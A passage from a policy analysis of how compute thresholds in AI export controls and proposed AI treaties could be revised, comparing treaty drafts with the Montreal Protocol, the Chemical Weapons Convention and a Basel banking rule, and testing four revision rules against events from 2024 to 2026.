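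Another advantage of a formula is that nobody can forget to apply it. When the bureau rewrote its rules in 2006, it found that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS figure in a licence-review procedure while they raised the main limit. A separate anti-terrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS, the speed of the 386. The bureau converted that limit to the new unit, at 0.00001 WT, without effectively raising it.

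One US official correctly objected that an index of this kind would have nothing to do with national security, but the limits that officials chose also had little to do with it.

The formula's main weakness is that it multiplies an MTOPS rating, so any error in the rating carries over to the limit. Suppose a new desktop chip doubles its rating through multimedia operations that are useless for designing weapons. The limit also doubles, and a vector supercomputer that was just above the old limit can now go to China without a licence, although neither machine's ability to simulate a warhead has changed. Clusters cause the opposite error, a limit that is too low. Set at eight times the rating of one chip, the limit would have been about 14,000 MTOPS in late 1999, when anyone with enough ordinary machines could already reach 70,000 by linking them.

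Advisers to the Commerce Department considered other measures that would have needed less updating. One was to count processors, so that a limit of eight would automatically allow more computing power as chips got faster, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. Other experts suggested controlling any machine fast enough for the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, which ranks them by a public benchmark. This would have taken account of the growth of clusters, which also appear on the list. But some industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any benchmark. A cluster's presence on the list also does not show that an export licence could have prevented someone from building it.

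## Treaty bodies that change technical limits: AI treaty drafts and two existing treaties

A US president could act alone to raise the limit on computer exports, but a limit in a treaty binds several governments, often rivals, that need a way to change it together. Three recent proposals for AI treaties leave changes to a conference of the parties or a technical body instead of a formula. None is in force, so evidence on how such bodies behave has to come from older treaties on chemicals.

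### Who may change the limit in each draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requiring safeguards for those above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva to review the ban threshold a year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that. Miotti and Wasil expect both thresholds to fall as algorithms and prompting techniques improve.

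Although the thresholds can be reviewed, the articles on revision contain no voting rule for changing them and don't specify whether a new threshold would bind a state that opposed it. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a divided conference could leave different countries with different limits. The parties would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Until the agency exists, the conference would probably need unanimity to change the thresholds.

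The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more detailed. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because anyone can download many of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

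A Coalition Technical Body may change these numbers. An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, oversees it, and either country can veto the body's decisions. The council acts only by consensus and can amend the treaty, with amendments taking effect as soon as its members agree. Other parties may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A country that dislikes a new limit can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must then give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

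*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under this treaty, AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. They could also add other measures. The proposal gives no starting number, review interval or procedure for settling disagreements between institutes. These omissions are less serious than they would be in the other two drafts, because models above the threshold would be audited, and developers would have to pause only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk.

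Still, the treaty needs some procedure for settling disagreements. Scholefield and colleagues consider US and Chinese membership essential, but when they wrote, China had no official national institute, and five Chinese organisations shared similar functions. If the American institute wanted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Chinese organisations wanted 10^24, the treaty would provide no way to choose between them.

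### An emergency change that lapses after 30 days

Only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes a fast procedure. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body may immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires the consent of every member.

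Ordinary changes stand unless a member vetoes them, so a country has to act openly to stop one, whereas it can stop an emergency change just by waiting.

Suppose researchers in country A, one of the two council members, find a method that cuts the compute needed for any capability tenfold. Tests of declared models reveal the gain. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP. Country B, which does not have the method, wants to keep the new limits, but country A would rather let its companies use their advantage.

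A can ask for more tests and withhold its consent without disputing the evidence, and the old limits then return on 31 March. After that, a company in A can train a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP without telling anyone. With the older methods, that run would have needed 9 × 10^22 FLOP, nine times the level at which monitoring was supposed to start. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster performs 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so this run would take less than a week.

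B controls larger runs more tightly. Each run above the monitoring limit needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list. B's inspectors could therefore refuse a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP even after the stricter ban had lapsed. The lapse weakens B most below the monitoring limit, where the draft doesn't require inspectors or approved techniques.

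The 30 days are also too short for some of the changes the power covers. For example, the Director-General could lower the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to two. The draft gives countries 120 days to find and move their clusters when the treaty starts. If they had the same time to comply with the emergency order, the order would lapse three months before their deadline.

The draft doesn't prevent the Director-General from issuing the same order again on 1 April. A could then use its veto, although it is unclear from the text whether a veto can end an emergency change before its 30 days are up. The Director-General serves four years and can be reappointed for four more. Reappointment presumably takes consensus, so either country could block it, which gives A a quieter way to apply pressure.

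Scher and colleagues defend careful review on the grounds that overzealous officials might otherwise impose restrictions with little or no benefit. Washington and Beijing would also probably not sign a treaty that let an international official bind them indefinitely. But the default poorly suits the treaty's purpose. Keeping a needless restriction deprives the world of some useful models for a while, whereas letting a necessary one lapse may allow someone to train a model that, on the draft's own premises, could kill everyone.

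A better rule would keep a lowered limit in force until the council agreed on a replacement. B might then hold A to an unnecessarily strict limit for commercial reasons, so the technical body should have to publish new evidence every few months to keep the limit in force. The emergency power should not be used to raise limits.

Scher and colleagues also count the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, and it does make them hard to raise. But a country that wants looser rules can get them by vetoing every reduction, because a fixed limit allows more capable models as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve after two years what originally took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which Scher and colleagues describe as near-frontier models of 2025.

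### Why the draft also restricts research

The draft is therefore meant to slow algorithmic progress itself. It restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

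Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, ordinary progress steadily lowers the compute needed for a dangerous model. Second, occasional breakthroughs lower it suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Third, an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start, which would make the limits of little use.

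The main benefit is clearest in the size of cluster that inspectors have to find. The table assumes that the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored must shrink as fast as efficiency improves. It compares the usual threefold efficiency gain a year with a gain of 20 percent, an invented figure for a research ban that works fairly well but doesn't stop all research.

| Years elapsed | Largest unmonitored cluster, threefold progress | Largest unmonitored cluster, 20 percent progress |
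|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 9.3 |

If research were unrestricted, inspectors would have to track individual chips after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. If progress were 20 percent a year, the limits would still apply only to equipment few individuals own, and a yearly review could keep up.

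Without such restrictions, even a well-run revision procedure only postpones the problem. Barnett similarly concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Restrictions on research would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, a number that governments could plausibly track. Barnett points out that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Restricting human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving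 its models about twice as fast as before makes that a practical concern in late 2026.

The boundary of restricted research is also a threshold, though not a numerical one. A government whose companies lead in a technique has a strong incentive to argue that the technique is useful only for a particular application. The technical body could move this boundary under the same rules as the compute limits, so the same country could veto the change.

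### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a revision procedure with a long record. The treaty limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. Its parties can tighten these limits through "adjustments", which bind every member without ratification. The procedure has four steps:

1. Expert assessments provide the basis for a proposal.
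2. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting. This must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies the parties, unless they choose another date.

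The requirement for two separate majorities replaced an earlier rule that the two-thirds majority represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the amendment text from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Under the earlier rule, a few countries with high consumption could block any change. An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power would have the same defect, because the United States alone holds most of the world's AI compute.

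The parties have used the procedure at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The 1987 treaty required developed countries only to halve their consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The adjustments of 1990 and 1992 lowered the limit to zero from January 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

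Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken seven to ten months from adoption to entry into force. Most of that time is a six-month wait after the depositary notifies the parties. The first adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those of November 1992 bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to a United Nations handbook. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that the depositary notified the parties of the 7 December 1995 adjustments on 5 February 1996, so the six months ended on 5 August. The most recent adjustments, from November 2018, took effect on 21 June 2019.

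Including the six months before the meeting, a change takes at least 13 to 16 months. If AI efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.3 to 4.3 in that time. A compute threshold that was right when a country proposed it would be far too high by the time it took effect.

The parties to the protocol avoid much of this problem because they adjust a timetable instead of a single number. For example, developed countries could still make some CFCs for developing countries' basic needs after 1996. Under the timetable, this allowance fell to 80 percent of its earlier level in 2003, 50 percent in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010. The first two cuts took effect between the adjustments of 1999 and 2007 without a new decision.

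An AI conference could do the same by adopting a limit that falls by a factor of three each year for five years, then meeting to correct the rate. If the conference deadlocked, the limit would keep falling, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would stay fixed. The conference would still need a faster procedure for sudden breakthroughs. Ozone negotiators rarely had that problem, because advances in chemistry do not make a CFC molecule more destructive.

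Adjustments also cover only chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted both kinds of change in Montreal in 1997. The adjustments took effect for all parties in 1998, while the amendment entered into force in 1999 for those that had ratified it. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* reports that the first four amendments, adopted between 1990 and 1999, did not reach universal ratification until 2014.

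Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore decide early which changes count as adjustments. If the fast procedure covered only training compute, a new limit on the compute that models use after training could take years to apply in every country. Scher and colleagues avoid this delay by letting the council amend the treaty without ratification by the other parties, but those parties then have to trust the United States and China to amend any part of it.

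### From the Salisbury attack to the Novichok listing

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Scher and colleagues note that the convention makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments. Its Executive Council, a group of 41 states unrelated to the council in the AI draft, examines a proposed change and makes a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no member state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the conference of all member states decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after notification.

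On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not then list any Novichok. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

| Date | Event | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
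| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of Novichoks | 7 |
| January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 10 |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, which sends the proposal to the conference | 13 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts this proposal and a separate Russian one | 21 |
| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect | 27 |

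This was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. Without Russia's objection, the Western proposal would have won approval in April 2019 and taken effect around October, so the objection delayed it by about eight months. Russia could not have blocked the listing if two thirds of the conference supported it. Under the AI draft, one objection from the United States or China would have blocked the change.

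Using Novichoks as weapons was illegal even during the delay, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The schedules mainly determine what inspectors monitor. In August 2020, ten weeks after the new listings took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the schedules, so only the general ban covered its use.

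Two of the AI drafts also include a general ban. Miotti and Wasil's draft prohibits human-level AI however little compute it takes, and Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits developing superintelligence by any means. These clauses are a weaker backstop than the general ban for chemicals. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a small sample, but inspectors cannot test a model before it exists, so they need a compute limit to decide when to intervene. Waiting 27 months for a new limit would be much too long, because at threefold progress a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall to about a twelfth in that time.

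Public lists of dangerous things also reveal information about them. The schedules give the chemical structure of each family of Novichoks. A public list of forbidden training methods would likewise reveal to every developer which methods work unusually well. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this by listing approved methods instead, so monitored runs can't use a new method until the technical body adds it to the list.

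### Bargaining, vetoes and control of the experts

A company can manipulate a formula by announcing or hiding a training run. Governments have more direct ways to manipulate a treaty body's decisions, most of them legal.

Vetoes give individual countries the most bargaining power. A country can trade its consent for something unrelated, such as looser chip export controls, and can demand more as the 30th day of an emergency change approaches. Adding members to the Executive Council would make the treaty more representative but would also add vetoes. If each member independently supports nine out of ten changes, a council of two approves 81 percent of them, and a council of five only 59 percent. Under the Montreal rule, no single state can demand much for its vote, because the others can outvote it.

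Bargaining can also produce better rules. At the 1990 meeting that adopted the first adjustments, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund that helped developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. Russia's counterproposal in 2019 added another Novichok and a separate group of nerve agents to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both bargains addressed the problem the treaty was meant to solve. When a country instead drops its veto in return for a trade concession, the deal does nothing for safety and encourages that country to create another deadlock.

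Government control of the experts is harder to detect. Governments run the AI Safety Institutes, so a government that wants a higher threshold can replace an institute's director or cut its budget before the institute recommends anything. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body learns about progress largely by testing models from declared training runs. A state could disclose strategically by keeping its most efficient methods out of those runs, and the body would conclude that the limits did not need to fall.

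Publishing the evidence makes such interference riskier. Expert panels have published periodic assessments for the Montreal Protocol since 1989, according to UNEP, so outsiders can compare a country's position with the science. The AI draft requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it learns, but the Director-General may share details with other parties or the public only if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Other countries could therefore struggle to tell an honest veto from a selfish one. The draft should require the body to publish each recommendation and require any country that vetoes one to give its reasons.

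Changing the definition of an operation can also change a limit. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training with numbers shorter than 32 bits. A company could argue that these shorter operations do not count, or that several of them equal one 32-bit operation. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Anyone who can revise the counting rule can still change the limit without changing the number, so the rule needs the same protection as the number.

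### How much notice companies get

| Rule | Who decides | Can one state stop a change? | Notice before a change binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Conference, later an agency | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues, ordinary change | Technical body | Yes, the United States or China | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency change | Director-General | Yes, after 30 days at the latest | None |
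| Scholefield and colleagues | AI Safety Institutes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Conference | No | Six months, plus six months before the vote |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change | Executive Council or conference | No, but it can delay one | 180 days |

The existing treaties give companies far more warning than the AI drafts would. The adjustments of November 1992 ended most production of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in developed countries from January 1994. Manufacturers had 13 months to prepare after the decision and already knew of the proposal before then. With similar notice, an AI company could finish nearly any training run it had already planned.

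Advance notice can undermine a ban because it gives companies time to act before the ban takes effect. If a chemical company increases production before the deadline, its stockpile eventually runs out, but an AI company that rushes a training run can copy and use the resulting model indefinitely. Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A lower AI limit should therefore apply to new runs immediately.

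Runs already in progress are harder to deal with. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but it has no rule for a run that was legal when it began and now exceeds a lowered limit. Letting the run finish could produce the kind of model the lower limit was meant to prevent, while stopping it could waste months of work over a limit that may lapse 30 days later. The parties could require the developer to pause the run and save the partly trained model under inspection, then compensate the developer for the idle chips if the lower limit lapsed.

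## One threshold under four revision rules, 2024 to 2026

Suppose four legislatures each adopt a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 1 August 2024, the day the EU AI Act entered into force, but write different rules for revising it. Three surprises follow over the next 28 months. A Chinese company builds a near-frontier model with unusually little compute, an American model turns out to be much better at hacking than expected from the trend, and outside evaluators find that one leading developer is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

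The four rules are:

1. An efficiency index lowers the threshold slightly every day, at a fixed rate of threefold a year. Estimates of efficiency gains differ so much that the table also shows a tenfold rate.
2. A frontier-linked rule sets the threshold at one-fifth of the largest known training run and updates it every quarter. The more usual one-tenth would have started it at 5 × 10^24, because the record in August 2024 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5 × 10^25.
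3. A technical body reviews the threshold every 1 February and 1 August. It doubles the number each time, to keep pace with the largest runs, and the change takes effect the same day.
4. A formula halves the threshold each year, but a technical body may override it by cutting the current value at once, by at most half. The threshold then stays at the lower level until the formula catches up. The body does this once, on 1 February 2025.

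The frontier-linked column uses Epoch AI's estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4, and the New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, so the last two rows show the results with either Grok 4 or GPT-6 Astra as the largest. All values are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the starting threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

| Date | Index, threefold a year | Index, tenfold a year | Frontier-linked | Six-monthly body | Formula with override |
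|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | 6.0 | 3.4 | 10 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 1 August 2025 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 93 | 40 | 3.5 |
| 7 April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 1.6 | 0.21 | 100 | 80 | 3.1 |
| 5 November 2026 (METR's estimate) | 0.83 | 0.055 | 100 or almost 200 | 160 | 2.1 |
| 1 December 2026 | 0.77 | 0.046 | 100 or almost 200 | 160 | 2.0 |

The third rule is the most artificial because nobody can calculate what a body would have decided. The European Commission had the same starting number and date, and its threshold apparently stayed at 10 throughout.

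By December 2026 the highest threshold is about 3,500 times the lowest, or more than 4,000 times if the regulator accepts the figure for GPT-6 Astra. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, with chips improving by 49 percent a year, a training run costs about $13,000 at the tenfold index's threshold, $210,000 at the threefold index's and $550,000 at the halving formula's. A regulator could not examine every model above any of these three thresholds, so they make sense only if the duties are light or a revenue test exempts small developers.

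### DeepSeek-R1: a surprise in speed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the training of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The surprise was mainly that developers moved faster than expected in a direction the rule already measures. A formula can in principle keep up with such progress if it adjusts the threshold fast enough.

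The threefold index misses R1 and the tenfold index catches it; a rate of about sevenfold a year is needed to catch it. At the threefold rate, the threshold reaches R1's level on about 1 June 2025, more than four months after the release. DeepSeek would have had ample notice, because a fixed rate lets a developer calculate the threshold for any future date. But whether the index caught R1 would have depended on a rate that legislators guessed in 2024, without any information about the model.

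The tenfold index also catches R1 by a small margin. If the true figure were 16 percent lower, R1 would escape, and two legitimate methods of counting training compute can differ by a factor of two. Three details of the law matter just as much:

- If the index moves once a year instead of daily, R1 escapes at either rate, because the first step comes in August 2025.
- If each run is subject to the threshold in force when training starts, R1 escapes again. Training takes at least two months or so, and in mid-November 2024 the tenfold index still stood at about 5 × 10^24.
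- If the law counts only the training that turned V3 into R1, the total is probably far below every threshold in the table. Epoch AI counts the two as one model in its forecasts, since R1 is V3 with further training.

Judging a training run by the threshold in force when it starts makes an index predictable for developers. A legislature that wants this predictability has to accept that a falling threshold takes effect with a delay of several months.

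The frontier-linked threshold stays at 10^25 in January. Grok 3 sets a record on 17 February, so the threshold rises to 9.3 × 10^25 on 1 April, and R1 goes from 40 percent of the threshold to 4 percent. The change relieves developers of duties, and they have six weeks' notice of it.

DeepSeek's openness about its training also helps keep R1 below the threshold under this rule. When Chinese developers disclosed too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI inferred a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method overestimates the compute used to train unusually efficient models. If a more secretive company had made a model as good as R1, the method might have wrongly put it above the threshold, which would have been useful because the threshold is meant to identify capable models.

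The body holds its first review 12 days after R1 appears. R1 is a near-frontier model at 40 percent of the threshold, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the growth of the largest runs is a reason to raise it. If the body follows its policy, the threshold doubles to 2 × 10^25. It could instead cut the threshold by 60 percent, though 12 days is little time to test a model and agree on a reason. If DeepSeek had released R1 on 2 February, the next scheduled review would have been six months away. The Parliament and Council could then take another three to six months under the EU's procedure for delegated acts.

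Under the fourth rule, the formula sets the threshold at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in January and would not lower it enough to cover R1 until late November. The override lowers it to 3.5 × 10^24 on 1 February, just low enough to cover R1. Anyone with a model between 3.5 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP comes under the law that day, without notice. If the duties are reports and tests, a grace period of a month or two for the paperwork would remove most of the hardship.

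R1 was partly a different kind of surprise, because a training threshold doesn't count the computing that reasoning models do when they answer. Epoch AI later found that progress on several measures of capability had clearly sped up, apparently at about the time reasoning models were released in 2024. It cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A higher index rate would account only for the average effect of such models.

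### Claude Mythos Preview: a surprise in kind

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before others exploited them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

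Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, for example by finding the input that lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer.

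It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

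None of this would have changed the threshold under any of the formulas. They count training operations or days since August 2024, and neither measures hacking ability. This was a surprise in kind, because the threshold does not measure the ability that changed.

The two falling thresholds would at least have covered the model, since any frontier run in 2026 is far above 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Coverage under the frontier-linked rule, with a threshold of 10^26, and the six-monthly body, with a threshold of 8 × 10^25, depends on the model's training compute, which Anthropic has not published. The company says its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26. Mythos Preview may be an exception, because Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes part of the jump to a renewed ability to make models larger. He does not consider Mythos a break in the trend after allowing for size and elapsed time,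 though he thinks the return to larger models is effectively a break itself.

If size explains most of the jump, a compute threshold worked as a first filter, because the surprising model was also large. But the regulator would not have known from the threshold to test for hacking in particular, so covering the model helps only if the duties include the right test.

The body's next scheduled review was on 1 August, almost four months after the announcement. In the first weeks the public evidence was confusing. Some testers had evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and on several older benchmarks both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Epoch AI could measure the gap properly only after other researchers released harder tests. It published its analysis on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released the next model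 in the family, Claude Mythos 5. By August the body would have had good evidence, but its decision would have applied mainly to later models.

A body with an override could have acted in April on Anthropic's warning and the British tests, but cutting the compute threshold would have been the wrong response. If efficiency triples each year, a seven-month lead equals a 1.9-fold efficiency gain, so a body that considered only speed would roughly halve the threshold. That would bring in many smaller models with no unusual hacking ability. It could also still miss some models that have such ability, since the start-up AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

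A better response would be a temporary second criterion, such as a hacking test for every new model above a modest level of general ability. Once officials have a suitable test, a formula can track later progress in hacking. Epoch AI's index would have been a natural choice, but it did not exist before the surprise.

### METR's estimate: a change of pace that was hard to see

In its report of 5 November 2026, METR gave a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers'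 models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so the speed-up does not change the threshold under the frontier-linked rule. In autumn 2026, that rule would raise the threshold if the regulator accepts the figure for GPT-6 Astra, and would otherwise leave it unchanged.

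An efficiency index should respond strongly to a doubling in the pace of progress. Effective compute grows ninefold in the year described in Anthropic's policy, so at twice that pace it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold. The table applies the same arithmetic to METR's other figures and shows where an index that had followed each rate since 1 October 2025 would have stood when the report appeared. The threefold index stood at 8.3 × 10^23.

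| Speed-up | Growth in effective compute per year | Implied efficiency gain per year | Correct threshold on 5 November 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end) | 17-fold | 5.8-fold | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 22-fold | 7.2-fold | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| 2 (central estimate for Anthropic) | 81-fold | 27-fold | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| 3 (high end) | 729-fold | 243-fold | 6.7 × 10^21 |

These figures are crude because they assume that a steady rise in benchmark scores reflects steady exponential growth in effective compute. Even so, the thresholds in the last column differ by a factor of 60, which shows why this estimate could not go straight into a formula. The row for all developers is the most relevant to an industry-wide law, and it implies that the threefold index was too high by a factor of 2.6.

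Even that row is uncertain. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the later acceleration look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

A fixed-rate index would never have reflected the change. An index that a statistical office recalculated every January would have reflected it in January 2027 at the earliest, 15 months after the acceleration began, and only if the office had access like METR's. The body that meets every six months would have held its August review 11 days before METR's staff started work at Anthropic. By its next review, on 1 February 2027, the report would have been public for almost three months, so developers would have had warning.

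Weaker public signs appeared much earlier. In the spring, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so a regulator could reasonably request internal data on the basis of such a figure but could hardly justify changing the threshold.

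A body with an override and a legal right to that data could have acted in August 2026, when Anthropic's private report already contained the numbers from which METR calculated a factor of 1.97. It might also have decided to wait, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Faster progress means that a dangerous model will arrive sooner, not that current models are dangerous.

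The body would still have to keep watching, though. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Two weeks after that assessment, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

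### A bank rule with a formula and an override

For more than a decade, bank regulators have used a formula that they may override. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Under this rule, banks hold extra capital while credit is booming and may use it to absorb losses and keep lending when the boom ends.

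The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation. A country's authority divides all the debt of households and non-financial companies by the country's annual output, and subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio:

gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − its trend

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8, but never below 0 or above 2.5%

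The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily. If credit is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets then needs another $1.25 billion of capital.

The formula only produces a guide. The Basel Committee expects authorities to use their own judgement and lets them consider house prices, surveys of lenders and anything else they find informative. Authorities must publish the guide regularly and explain what they based their decision on. They have this freedom partly because the ratio also rises when GDP falls. In a recession the formula can indicate that banks need more capital just when they should be lending, and an authority should then ignore it. The count of software flaws in 2026 had a similar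 defect, since it rose partly because companies spent more on looking for them.

The Committee also has authorities announce increases in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, to give banks time to raise capital, while cuts apply immediately. An authority that releases the buffer should say how long it expects the release to last.

If a French bank lends in Spain, for example, France may require a larger buffer for those loans than Spain does, but should not accept a smaller one. This stops countries from competing to be lenient. Countries must match each other's buffers only up to 2.5 percent, though a country may set a higher one for its own banks.

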